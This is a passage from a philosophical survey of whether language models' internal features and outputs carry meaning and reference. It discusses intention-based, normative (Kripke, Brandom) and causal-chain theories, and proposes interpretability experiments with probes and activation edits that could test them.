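Representations can also differ in format. Some are like arbitrary names, in that the pattern of vehicles doesn't mirror the things they stand for, as in some ways of numbering tokens. Others have an analogue format, in which small differences between vehicles match small differences between the things represented, so a little noise causes only a little error. For Mallory, a format becomes structural only when the system's computations use the relations between vehicles. If this is right, even a complete and correct list of labels for an autoencoder's features would leave out much of what the model represents. Labelling the points for Paris and Brussels, for example, would miss any content carried by the distance between them.

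People in different fields may also mean different things when they call a feature a representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the notion of representation in AI differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and the philosophy of science in its semantic content, its capacity for misrepresentation and its use. Some of the dispute over labels might therefore be about what the word "representation" means. An engineer may call any learned pattern a representation of whatever it correlates with, whereas a cognitive scientist may expect a representation to be capable of error. Korznikov and colleagues' results are a problem for the engineer because they cast doubt on whether the patterns reflect what the network learned. Even if the patterns are real, the cognitive scientist would want to know what makes a feature mistaken when it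 is active on the wrong text.

In the same collection, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa defend the vagueness of "representation" in neuroscience because it leaves researchers free to choose among theories. Vagueness is less useful in feature labels, since a reader who sees "Golden Gate Bridge" beside a feature will usually assume the strongest meaning.

### Contents with no human equivalent

Whether a person or a language model writes a feature's label, the label is a short phrase in a human language, which assumes that people have a concept for the feature's content. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that they always do. Models have different training histories from ours and succeed or fail by different standards, so the contents of their states may be partly or fully "alien". A model might track properties of the world that help with prediction without dividing the world up as people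 do. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* goes further and asks whether AI systems might need a different theory of what gives a state its content, and how anyone could recognise alien contents as contents at all.

Suppose a feature is strongly active on apologies, weather warnings and the last lines of recipes, and that grouping these together helps the model predict how a text will continue. The automatic labeller might call it "polite closings" and score poorly. Researchers would probably class the feature as uninterpretable, although it might be accurate by a standard that no English phrase expresses.

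But a meaningless feature would look much the same. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the pattern of activity at random, about 70% of the features scored 0.7 or less. A low score could therefore mean that the content is alien, that the autoencoder has divided the activations in the wrong place, or that the feature has no content. To narrow this down, researchers could remove the feature and check whether this harms the model's predictions more than removing a random pattern of the same size. If it did much more harm, and the same odd kind of text activated the feature in new collections, the feature would be hard to dismiss as noise.

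This test would show that the model uses the grouping. Researchers would still have to decide whether the feature is about something in the world or only about a class of texts. That is even harder than for the Golden Gate Bridge, because nobody has a name for the thing the feature might be about. With the bridge, researchers can at least identify the object the texts describe and ask whether the feature's errors are errors about it.

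## Theories that tie meaning to intentions or to norms

Some philosophers would deny that a model's sentences mean anything even if researchers had correctly labelled every feature in the model and shown that the model uses all of them. On their view, a sentence gets its meaning from what the speaker is trying to do with it, or from what other people may demand of the speaker afterwards. A model would then need intentions, or a place in a practice whose members correct one another and ask for reasons. These theories are mainly about words, so a model's internal state could be about the Golden Gate Bridge even if the sentence it helps to produce means nothing.

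### Intending to be understood

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed the best-known theory of the first kind in 1957. In one of his examples, someone leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him. The handkerchief may change what the detective believes, but nobody has told the detective anything. To tell him something, the culprit would have to let him see what she wanted him to believe. On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

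1. the utterance to produce some response in an audience, such as a belief,
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this, and
3. that recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding.

Planting the handkerchief involves only the first intention. A chatbot's output changes people's beliefs too, so a Gricean wants to know whether the chatbot has anything like the other two intentions.

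Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. An expression also has a standing meaning, s, that is the same in every context. A listener who hears "It's cold in here" understands from s that the remark is about temperature, then uses her knowledge of the speaker and the room to conclude that he wants the window closed. Someone who accepts this definition can accept that a model's activations contain a map of France without concluding that the model grasps meaning, because a map is not an intent.

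Some philosophers give intentions an even larger role. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), combining Grice's approach with David Kaplan's work on what makes two tokens the same word implies that a speaker's intention determines both which word she produces and what it means. A chatbot without intentions would then not have produced the word "bat", only something that looks like it. As its title indicates, the paper itself concludes that chatbots do produce meaningful language.

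### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the most direct argument from intentions:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have them.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

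Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention settles what "bat" meant, even though her listeners could not reasonably have interpreted her that way. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

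Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions matter even when a word is not ambiguous, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention helps to determine which variety she is speaking. Conventions limit what she can intend, so she can't make a word mean whatever she likes, but she needs attitudes of her own to adopt one set of conventions.

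The premise would be implausible if it required speakers to think about conventions, since small children talk without doing so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes. For example, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. Her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the first concept, not the second, explaining why she says "bat".

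They base their case for the second premise on how models work. Tokens are common strings of characters that need not be units of meaning. A model starts from the same numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. Transformers also process images, proteins and brain scans, so nothing in the architecture marks its input as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the missing token. Models also pick each token partly at random, and can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different runs. Sita also chooses among different wordings, but all of hers express the same belief.

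Some philosophers object that a name can refer to someone because of its history in a community, regardless of what the speaker knows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name in this way itself takes an intention. Others hold that a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply, which applies Newman's objection to logic, is that the role is too easy to fill. A model may use "and" according to the rules of logic, so that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and A and B each follow from "A and B". But an electrical switch that lets current through only when two other switches are on has the same structure, and the switch doesn't mean "and".

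Most readers will first object that chatbots' answers seem meaningful and that people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace the words "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita can read the trail, and may picture the animal or a sports bat, but the ant has said nothing. They call what she reads into the trail ersatz meaning, which people attribute to words by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. The pretence can be useful. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, only the animal sense of "bat" makes the reply relevant, and a reader who chooses that sense learns something true.

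Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the copies, but say that a copy of a book is meaningful because the machine preserves what the author wrote. To argue that models don't preserve meaning in this way, they imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but a wildly different interpretation. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. They infer that models are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible, only to something that accompanies intelligibility.

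This test seems to rule out too much. A photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that its copies have meaning. So a process can pass meaning on even if such a change would not affect its output. The difference must be that the photocopier repeats a text while the model composes new ones. That is a better reason to doubt that the model's text has meaning, though it leaves open how much a process may rearrange its sources before their meaning is lost.

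### What evidence of an intention would look like

The second premise is partly a claim about what happens inside a network, so interpretability research can test it. The claim that "bat" always gets the same numbers is true only where the text enters the network. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that attention then adjusts those numbers to fit the surrounding words, which Word2Vec could not do. A model's activation at "bat" will therefore be different when it has been writing about caves than when it has been writing about cricket.

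Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, which is close to what researchers look for with probes and interventions. Suppose a model is about to write "A bat is stuck in the window" at the start of a story. Researchers could train a probe on other texts to tell the two kinds of bat apart, apply it at the word "bat", and check whether its output predicts how the story continues. They could then shift the activation from the animal sense towards the cricket bat sense. If the next sentence changed from "It flapped its wings" to "Someone had thrown it", the activation would have played much of the role that Sita's concept plays for her.

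The same experiment would bear on the argument from randomness. Researchers could let the model continue the story 100 times. If the sentences varied but the kind of bat stayed the same, chance would affect only the wording, as it might for Sita. If the kind of bat changed from run to run, and nothing in the activation at "bat" predicted the kind, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be right that the word had no settled meaning when the model produced it.

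There is already evidence that language models represent the other party's intentions. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) trained linear probes to decode whether a user who shares something wants the model to recognise it or to evaluate it. The probes worked on six models from four families, and also on versions that had not been fine-tuned. Kwon reports that they did not depend on surface wording and that they generalised to cases where the user only implied what they wanted. The intent was decodable several layers before it affected the output, and three of the six models did not act on it by default. Kwon changed this by intervening on the activations, but an intervention strong enough to do so could also make a model override an explicit request.

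On Bender and Koller's definition, a model that infers what a user wants from what the user writes has done a small part of what understanding requires. This is not very surprising, because what people want affects what they write next, so tracking it helps a network predict text. But choosing between recognition and evaluation is far simpler than working out what "coconut" refers to. Kwon's result also concerns the user's intentions, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about the model's own.

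Evidence that a model had intentions of Grice's kind would have to be more elaborate. Suppose a model is warning a user not to mix two cleaning products. Researchers would first look for a state that represents the belief the model is trying to produce in the user, that the mixture is dangerous. They would then look for a separate state that represents how the user has taken the message, and edit only that one, so that the model treats the user as having taken the warning for a joke. A model that intended the user to recognise its purpose should then make that purpose clear, for instance by adding "I'm serious", even if the user's actual message showed no misunderstanding. A model that merely tended to produce warnings after questions about bleach would not be expected to change its response.

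Someone who rejects the first steps of the argument about content need not accept this as proof. A sceptic could say that the edited state is about patterns in conversations, not the user's beliefs, just as a state that encodes the latitude of Paris might be about text. Evidence of an intention therefore depends on the same missing premise as evidence of content. Anyone who agrees with John Searle that intentions depend on consciousness would also ask for evidence of consciousness, which none of these experiments is designed to provide. Still, experiments can do more to test the second premise of the argument than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's discussion suggests. They take the way models process tokens to show that models cannot have the right attitudes, but it shows only that the first layer contains no sign of them.

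### Meaning without the speaker's intention

Other replies reject the first premise and need no evidence from inside a model. Grindrod uses the philosopher Emma Borg's distinction between setting up a convention and following it. Even if no word would have acquired a meaning unless people had intended to communicate, it does not follow that each later speaker must have such an intention. A driver can keep to the left without thinking about the people who created that convention or their reasons for it.

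This reply has to deal with ambiguity, which is where intentions seem most necessary. Grindrod cites Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens after an utterance can settle what a word referred to. If a chatbot writes "A bat is stuck in the window" and then "It flapped its wings", the second sentence would make the first one about an animal. This works for the chatbot, but it has the odd result that whatever Sita said next could change the meaning of her mistaken remark. Grindrod is also drawn to a view that Michaelson and Ethan Nowak defend for words such as "that". On this view, one use of a word can have several meanings at once, some depending on the speaker's intentions and others on what is publicly available. Intentions would then be one way for words to get their meaning, and language models' words might get theirs in another. Grindrod admits that the alternatives to intention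 often rely on pointing, tone of voice or what stands out in a scene, and a chatbot has little access to any of these.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, accept that meaning and intention go together but argue that models have both. They deliberately start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from computational details or an existing theory of mind. They then add plausible links between mental capacities. Answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. So on their view, a system that really answers questions has beliefs and intentions.

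The rest of Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on their starting point, that chatbots answer questions. They defend this description against the charge that it is loose or metaphorical, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject it, since they think that a chatbot only seems to answer questions. Cappelen and Dever's approach also makes the findings of earlier sections nearly irrelevant. If a system plainly answered a question, a probe's failure to find the corresponding belief would be only weak evidence that the system lacked it.

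### Plus, quus and a decoded state

A second group of philosophers would say that even if a model had all the inner states one could ask for, they wouldn't explain what makes one use of a word correct and another a mistake. Their main argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models.

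Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past answers fit both addition and quus. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic and asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

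The natural reply is that she was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that a disposition concerns what she will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. People are disposed to make mistakes. If "plus" meant whatever function matched her dispositions, her answer to a sum she regularly got wrong would be correct.

Suppose a small network has learned to add from examples in which both numbers are below 57, and a probe recovers the answer from its activations. The researchers label the decoded state "the sum". They could equally have labelled it "the quum", the result of applying quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Editing the state doesn't show which label is right, because changing the decoded answer from 50 to 60 makes the network print 60 on either interpretation. So they test the network on 68 + 57, and the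 state encodes 5, which is the quum.

| Input | Sum | Quum | Decoded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 41 + 15 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 5 |

The state is either a mistaken record of the sum or a correct record of the quum. Because a network accepts inputs only up to a limited length, researchers could in principle test it on every possible input and know its dispositions completely, which nobody can do for a person. They would still have to decide which outputs to count as mistakes.

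Real networks do something comparable to printing 5. Barman and colleagues found that models add numbers almost perfectly up to the longest length in their training data, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research moved the point of collapse, some of them a long way, but none removed it. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should keep adding correctly on longer numbers, or at worst decline gradually, as it would if it were only running short of memory.

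This is good evidence about how the models add, but Kripke's problem is a separate matter. Someone who loses track while adding two 30-digit numbers in her head still means addition by "plus". Even if a network never failed, the sceptic could ask why it means addition rather than a function that differs from addition starting at the first number nobody had tried. Barman and colleagues propose testing whether models can form a general rule and apply it to new cases, for instance by asking them to turn a word problem into a function and then use it with different quantities. Such tests are better than ordinary benchmarks, but each still covers only a finite set of cases.

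Interpretability research seems to offer a way out of this problem, because it can examine the procedure as well as the answers. If a network added column by column and failed on long numbers only because it lost track of the columns, it would be reasonable to call it an adding network that breaks down. Kripke considered a similar reply about calculators. He argued that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer meant it to do, which can't be determined from the machine alone. An engineer who wanted a device that stopped adding at a certain length could call the same breakdown a success. David Lewis's view that some functions are more natural candidates for meaning than others gives a reason to prefer addition to quus, and the discovered procedure would strengthen that reason. But on this reply the standard of correctness still comes partly from the naturalness of addition,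 which the activations don't contain.

Kripke's own answer is that no fact about a person considered alone settles what she means. Other people say that she means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when her answers differ. Barman and colleagues point out that a community holds a speaker to a rule through ongoing practice, whereas a model at test time faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. That describes testing fairly, but it leaves out fine-tuning, in which people correct the model and its weights change as a result.

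### Commitments and the people who keep track of them

The philosopher Robert Brandom makes correction central to meaning. Suppose Anna tells Ben that the bakery is open. On Brandom's account, she has committed herself to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the bakery isn't shut. If Ben asks how she knows, she has to give a reason, perhaps that she saw people buying bread, or withdraw the claim. If her reason is good, she is entitled to the commitment, and Ben may repeat the claim on her authority. Brandom calls the way speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements scorekeeping. He holds that a sentence gets its meaning from the part it plays in this game of giving and asking for reasons.

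Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is as reliable as a person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that nothing can be red and green all over, so it has made no claim. A language model handles such inferences well, which seems to make it a better candidate for making claims, but it doesn't obviously take responsibility for them. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to describe what happens when a model's wording is stronger than its evidence. A reader may treat "the evidence is settled" as a sound basis for further reasoning, and the overstatement then spreads to conclusions for which nobody will ever hold the model to account.

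Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, concludes from Brandom and Wittgenstein that only the human side of a conversation with a chatbot involves norms. People decide whether an output is correct, people bear responsibility for it, and its standing depends on what people do with it. Fenoglio says that these conditions hold however capable models become, though attributing responsibility to the wrong party does more harm when the model is more powerful.

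This position is the clearest case of a theory that could accept every finding in interpretability and still deny that models mean anything. Fenoglio discusses Jack Lindsey's research, which inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and tested whether the model's reports about its own states changed accordingly. In current models they sometimes did, though unreliably. Fenoglio replies that such a report may depend on an internal state without being a commitment that others can challenge. Fenoglio's criterion is a position in a practice, and "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Fenoglio also follows Kripke in holding that no fact about an isolated system settles what counts as correct, so evidence from activations would not satisfy the criterion either.

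The claim is less strange than it sounds. A brain scan could not establish that someone is a magistrate, because that depends on her appointment and on how other people treat her decisions. But the comparison also limits what Fenoglio can conclude from a model's internals, since a scan that found nothing judicial would not show that she wasn't a magistrate. A magistrate also needs certain abilities, such as remembering what the witnesses said, and one could investigate those by studying her brain.

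Researchers could similarly test whether a model has the abilities that scorekeeping requires. Moves in a conversation change who is committed to what, much as moves in Othello change who owns which square. Suppose Anna says that the bakery is open, Ben repeats it, and Anna then takes it back. A probe might recover that Ben is still committed to the claim but Anna isn't, and editing that state should change whom the model asks for an explanation. Success would show that the model keeps score of speakers' commitments, but not that it has commitments of its own, since tracking commitments doesn't require making any.

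### Whether models can be players

The replies to Brandom's followers are mostly about how models are trained and used, and they rarely draw on interpretability. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that training already supplies a standard of correctness. When raters prefer one answer to another, the lower-ranked answer counts against the behaviour that produced it. Arai and Tsugawa treat this as a form of the sanction that Brandom associates with norms. They conclude that models and people establish together what is correct, through a shared practice. They add that models can now rate one another's outputs without human participants.

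Raters treat some answers as mistakes, so this reply provides what Kripke's sceptic says dispositions lack, a difference between what the model does and what it ought to do. That standard comes from human judgement, much as it does in the account on which training selects states for a function. But Brandom requires more. A dog's performance can be right or wrong by its trainer's standard without the dog having claimed anything. Scorekeeping must be mutual, and a model in training has no way to object that a rater was mistaken. Fenoglio argues that conventions arising among models that rate one another are only stable patterns until people treat them as norms.

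Brandom is wary of explaining norms by regularities in behaviour, because such explanations may leave no room for the difference between what people do and what they should do. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) comes close to the view he rejects when it describes rules as models of consistencies observed in behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa try to avoid the problem by distinguishing the point of view of participants in a practice, who take a norm as a guide to what to do, from that of an outside observer, who sees only dispositions. This may be right, but it assumes that a model shares the participants' point of view, which is the point in dispute.

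In their one suggestion that draws on interpretability, Arai and Tsugawa wonder whether some attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in each layer) could be the key to norms in language models. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, and other heads suppress tokens that have already appeared. Arai and Tsugawa connect such heads to norms because Brandom is interested in which claims exclude which others. This seems unlikely to work. A head that lowers the probability of "green" after "red" makes the model less likely to say that an apple is both, but it doesn't make saying so wrong.

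Another part of their case is hard to reconcile with the findings. They describe language models as saying nothing about the structure of the world, because people could replace every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored" and the model would come to agree. But a child who had never seen an apple and heard only that apples were rainbow-colored would believe it too. Her belief would be false but still about apples, so the ease of misleading a system doesn't show that the system represents nothing. Inferentialists don't need to claim that models say nothing about the world. They can accept that Llama-2 contains information about where cities are, and that this information helps the model draw the right inferences, while denying that it gives the word "Paris" its meaning.

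One could also reply that users already hold chatbots to account. They ask for sources and point out contradictions, and the chatbot gives a reason or withdraws what it said. On the surface this looks much like the exchange between Anna and Ben. But a case with more at stake supports Fenoglio. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled on a complaint from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Still, an employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong advice, and nobody concludes that the employee's words were meaningless. The larger difference is that the employee can lose her reputation or her job, whereas the chatbot usually begins the next conversation with no record of the complaint.

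If meaning depends on facing such consequences, some human speech might not count as meaningful either. A two-year-old who says "dog" can't justify the claim, and nobody blames her if she is wrong. Adults with severe memory loss may be unable to recall what they said a minute ago, let alone defend it, yet their words plainly mean something. Cappelen and Dever use similar comparisons to argue against many of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for thought and language, saying it would be discriminatory to require of models what some people lack. A follower of Brandom can answer that other people treat the child as someone learning to take part, and the adult as someone who has long taken part. Standing then depends on how a community treats a speaker, not on the speaker's present abilities. But a community could decide to treat a model the same way, and Fenoglio leaves open whether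 artificial systems could gain normative standing under future institutions.

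## Reference inherited from human speakers

A model's words may get their reference from a history of use, whether or not anyone treats the model as a speaker. On this account, "Paris" in a chatbot's answer refers to the city because people gave the city that name, others learned it from them, and some of those learners wrote the text the model was trained on. Reference would then come from outside the network, so establishing it would not require probing the network.

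### Chains of use

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this account in the 1970s against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Kripke imagined a man who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist. That description fits many people, including Murray Gell-Mann, but the man still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. Kripke explained this by a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches someone who knows almost nothing about the person it names.

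A speaker can inherit a name's reference even when the information that comes with the name is false. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student called Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his one substantial belief about "Peano" is true only of Gödel.

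Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". On an imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have believed the same things about what they called water. Yet the word referred to H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other, because those were the liquids each community had been talking about. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to experts about which trees those are.

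### The argument from training text

Suppose Luke reads that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and a model trained on that sentence writes the same thing. Luke has never met Peano, couldn't recognise him and knows no substantial facts about him, yet he still refers to Peano when he uses the name, so lacking these things can't by itself stop the model's word from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's word refers because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They accept that the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what the symbols stand for. But a model's training text consists of symbols that people have already used to refer, and that history may be enough for the model's words to refer even if the model has no access to it.

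Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn from text which words go with which things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the system's words refer to those things. Bender and Koller's octopus could use a word that refers to coconuts without being able to recognise one, much as Luke can refer to Peano without being able to recognise him.

This argument doesn't rely on any finding about internal states. Lederman and Mahowald illustrate this in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* with a very crude program that copies single words picked at random from human writing. They hold that when it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, just as it would on a photocopy of a page that had blown into the machine by accident. The program has no internal map, board or truth direction. If they are right, someone could reject every interpretability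 result described so far and still accept that the names models produce refer.

The people who wrote "Paris" were mostly using the name for the city, and the model's word inherits that use. The argument therefore also avoids the problem with the latitude of Paris, and Putnam's swap of Paris and Marseille fails. But the conclusion covers only words. It doesn't follow that any activation is about Paris, or that the model itself refers to the city when it produces the name.

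Chains of use also suit some words better than others. Nobody named fairness by pointing at it, and "although" doesn't stand for anything. An internalist such as Noam Chomsky would object even to the treatment of names, since he regards referring as something people do with words, not a relation between words and things. On that view, no history of use could make the word "Paris" itself refer to the city. But the same would be true of the word in a printed atlas, so this is a reason to reject the question of whether models' words refer, not evidence of a problem specific to models.

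Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether models' words refer depends on whether models belong to our linguistic community. They count models' ordinary conversation as a point in favour, but don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They close with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. They expect most people would say that Izzy's word "Peano" refers to Peano. This is a good reply to Cojocariu's claim that a speaker must first have had some direct contact with things. It helps less with whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, because Izzy is a person and presumably has intentions.

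### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke required the receiver of a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, he has started a new chain.

It matters how demanding this intention is. Luke's case shows that he needn't intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that a speaker must at least implicitly intend to follow her community's use, as small children seem to do. They leave open whether models can have this intention, and cite Gary Ostertag, who argues that models don't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also hold that borrowing a name requires an intention. Mallory raised the same difficulty in 2023, objecting that the machine does not secure the causal chain from training text to output by intentionally repeating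 words.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, answers Mallory while granting that models have no mental states at all. He separates the moment when a speaker first picks up a name from her later uses of it. When she picks it up, something must tie her future use to the use she learned from, and in people that is an intention. Afterwards she can say the name automatically, and it keeps its reference unless she decides to use it differently. A system without intentions can't make that decision, so it needs a substitute for intention only when it first picks up the name. Koch argues that the model's design is that substitute, because developers build models to use words as the training texts do. He thinks Kripke could agree, since Kripke required the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark, and the design excludes them too.

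A chatbot designed to follow human use can still sometimes use a familiar name for something new. If a user writes that she has named her aardvark Napoleon and asks what to feed him, the chatbot will answer about the aardvark. Koch can accept this, because he allows that a chatbot may pick up a name from a chat message. But the model now has two chains of use for the name, one going back to the emperor and one to the aardvark, and its general design to follow human use doesn't determine which chain a particular answer continues.

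*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, denies that models join chains of use. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which does not depend on what the philosophers meant. This comparison underrates training. A count of "and" discards everything else on the page, while a network trained on a page about Peano may later produce his name because of that page. The paper's evidence is also weak, since much of it is ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works. In one quoted exchange, ChatGPT attributes these descriptions to public documents rather than to any ability to observe its own workings.

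The essay still concludes that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because its designers meant it to give true answers. A thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true for a similar reason, though the thermostat intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald point out a problem with relying on designers' intentions. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built an identical model as a chatbot, only the chatbot's words would mean something, which would be odd.

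In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić give a more radical reply, that even people don't need the intention. They argue from slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat". She has produced the word "bat" without intending to, so her intention can't have made it that word. They propose instead that a word's identity depends on which item the speaker's language system selected, and on the history of that item. English has two words spelt "racket", one from Arabic for the sporting equipment and one from Middle English for a loud noise. Which of them a speaker has produced depends on which item her mental lexicon supplied.

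They add the case of a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then carries out a test can fairly claim to have followed instructions. These cases are good evidence that words can mean something the person using them didn't intend on that occasion. They are weaker evidence about a system that never intends anything, because the doctor and the person with the tennis bat are competent speakers whose words usually match what they intend.

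### Names that nobody has used before

Inheritance can't explain how a name refers when the model has just made it up. Lederman and Mahowald raise this problem for a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models, like libraries, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. On this view, anything the models' words mean must derive from what people meant.

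Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view for new sentences made of old words. A program that replaced "Shakespeare" with a random name might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because "Plato" keeps its reference and the sentence keeps its grammar. A language model does something similar on a larger scale. It produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. This suggests to them that it passes on whatever binds words into meaningful sentences.

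Then they asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no text in the training data uses it for him. In a harder version, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it using those names, so the things named didn't exist until the model drew them.

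People might still supply the reference in some other way, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each candidate. Raters can't be the source if models without fine-tuning would manage the task too. The prompt's writer can't be the source if a random process might have produced the same prompt. Readers can make sense of almost anything, including a frog's croak before rain that happens to sound like "rain". Lederman and Mahowald consider readers the best option for a bibliotechnist, but only if someone can explain why the frog isn't speaking English.

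Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have intentions after all. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, meaning accurately, across many situations and without much calculation. Saying that a friend desires coffee helps us predict a good deal, but saying that an apple "desires" to fall adds nothing to what we could already predict. Interpretationists don't require any particular internal state to correspond to each belief, so Lederman and Mahowald expect that better interpretability research won't undermine the case for models having these attitudes, just as neuroscience doesn't undermine the case for ours.

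Internal evidence seems more relevant than that, even on their own terms. They say that the chatbot ELIZA has no beliefs because a look-up table explains its behaviour better. Someone who had only talked to ELIZA for an hour might not know this, but would quickly learn it by reading the program. Knowing a mechanism can therefore supply the rival explanation that an interpretationist has to compare with beliefs and desires.

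Interpretability findings also bear on whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre at all. Most of the facts also fit Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. Researchers could adapt the test for the two senses of "bat". If they could decode Robespierre from the activation at the new name, and shifting that activation towards Marie Antoinette made the model give facts about her instead, the model had settled on a person before describing him. If not, and repeated runs from that point described different people, the name referred to nobody when it first appeared, though the later facts might have given it a reference.

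A positive result could even help the bibliotechnist. The state behind "Marion Starlight" might be the one that training on texts about Robespierre produced, and the new name would then inherit its reference from the old one through the network's internals. This wouldn't work for the drawing, where there is no old name to inherit from. A model might instead fix the reference of a new name with a description, such as "the left-hand chimney in the picture above", whose words have inherited meanings. Koch thinks it plausible that models could introduce names this way, but the standard theory Lederman and Mahowald describe would still require an intention.

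### Starting from what chatbots do

Cappelen and Dever do not need inherited reference, since *Going Whole Hog* starts from the observation that chatbots answer questions. They spend much of their effort answering objections based on how models work, such as the claim that a model is just autocomplete. They compare this to inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player from the fact that he is one. A model can be autocomplete and also answer questions, just as a hundred-dollar bill is woven cotton and linen and also worth a hundred dollars.

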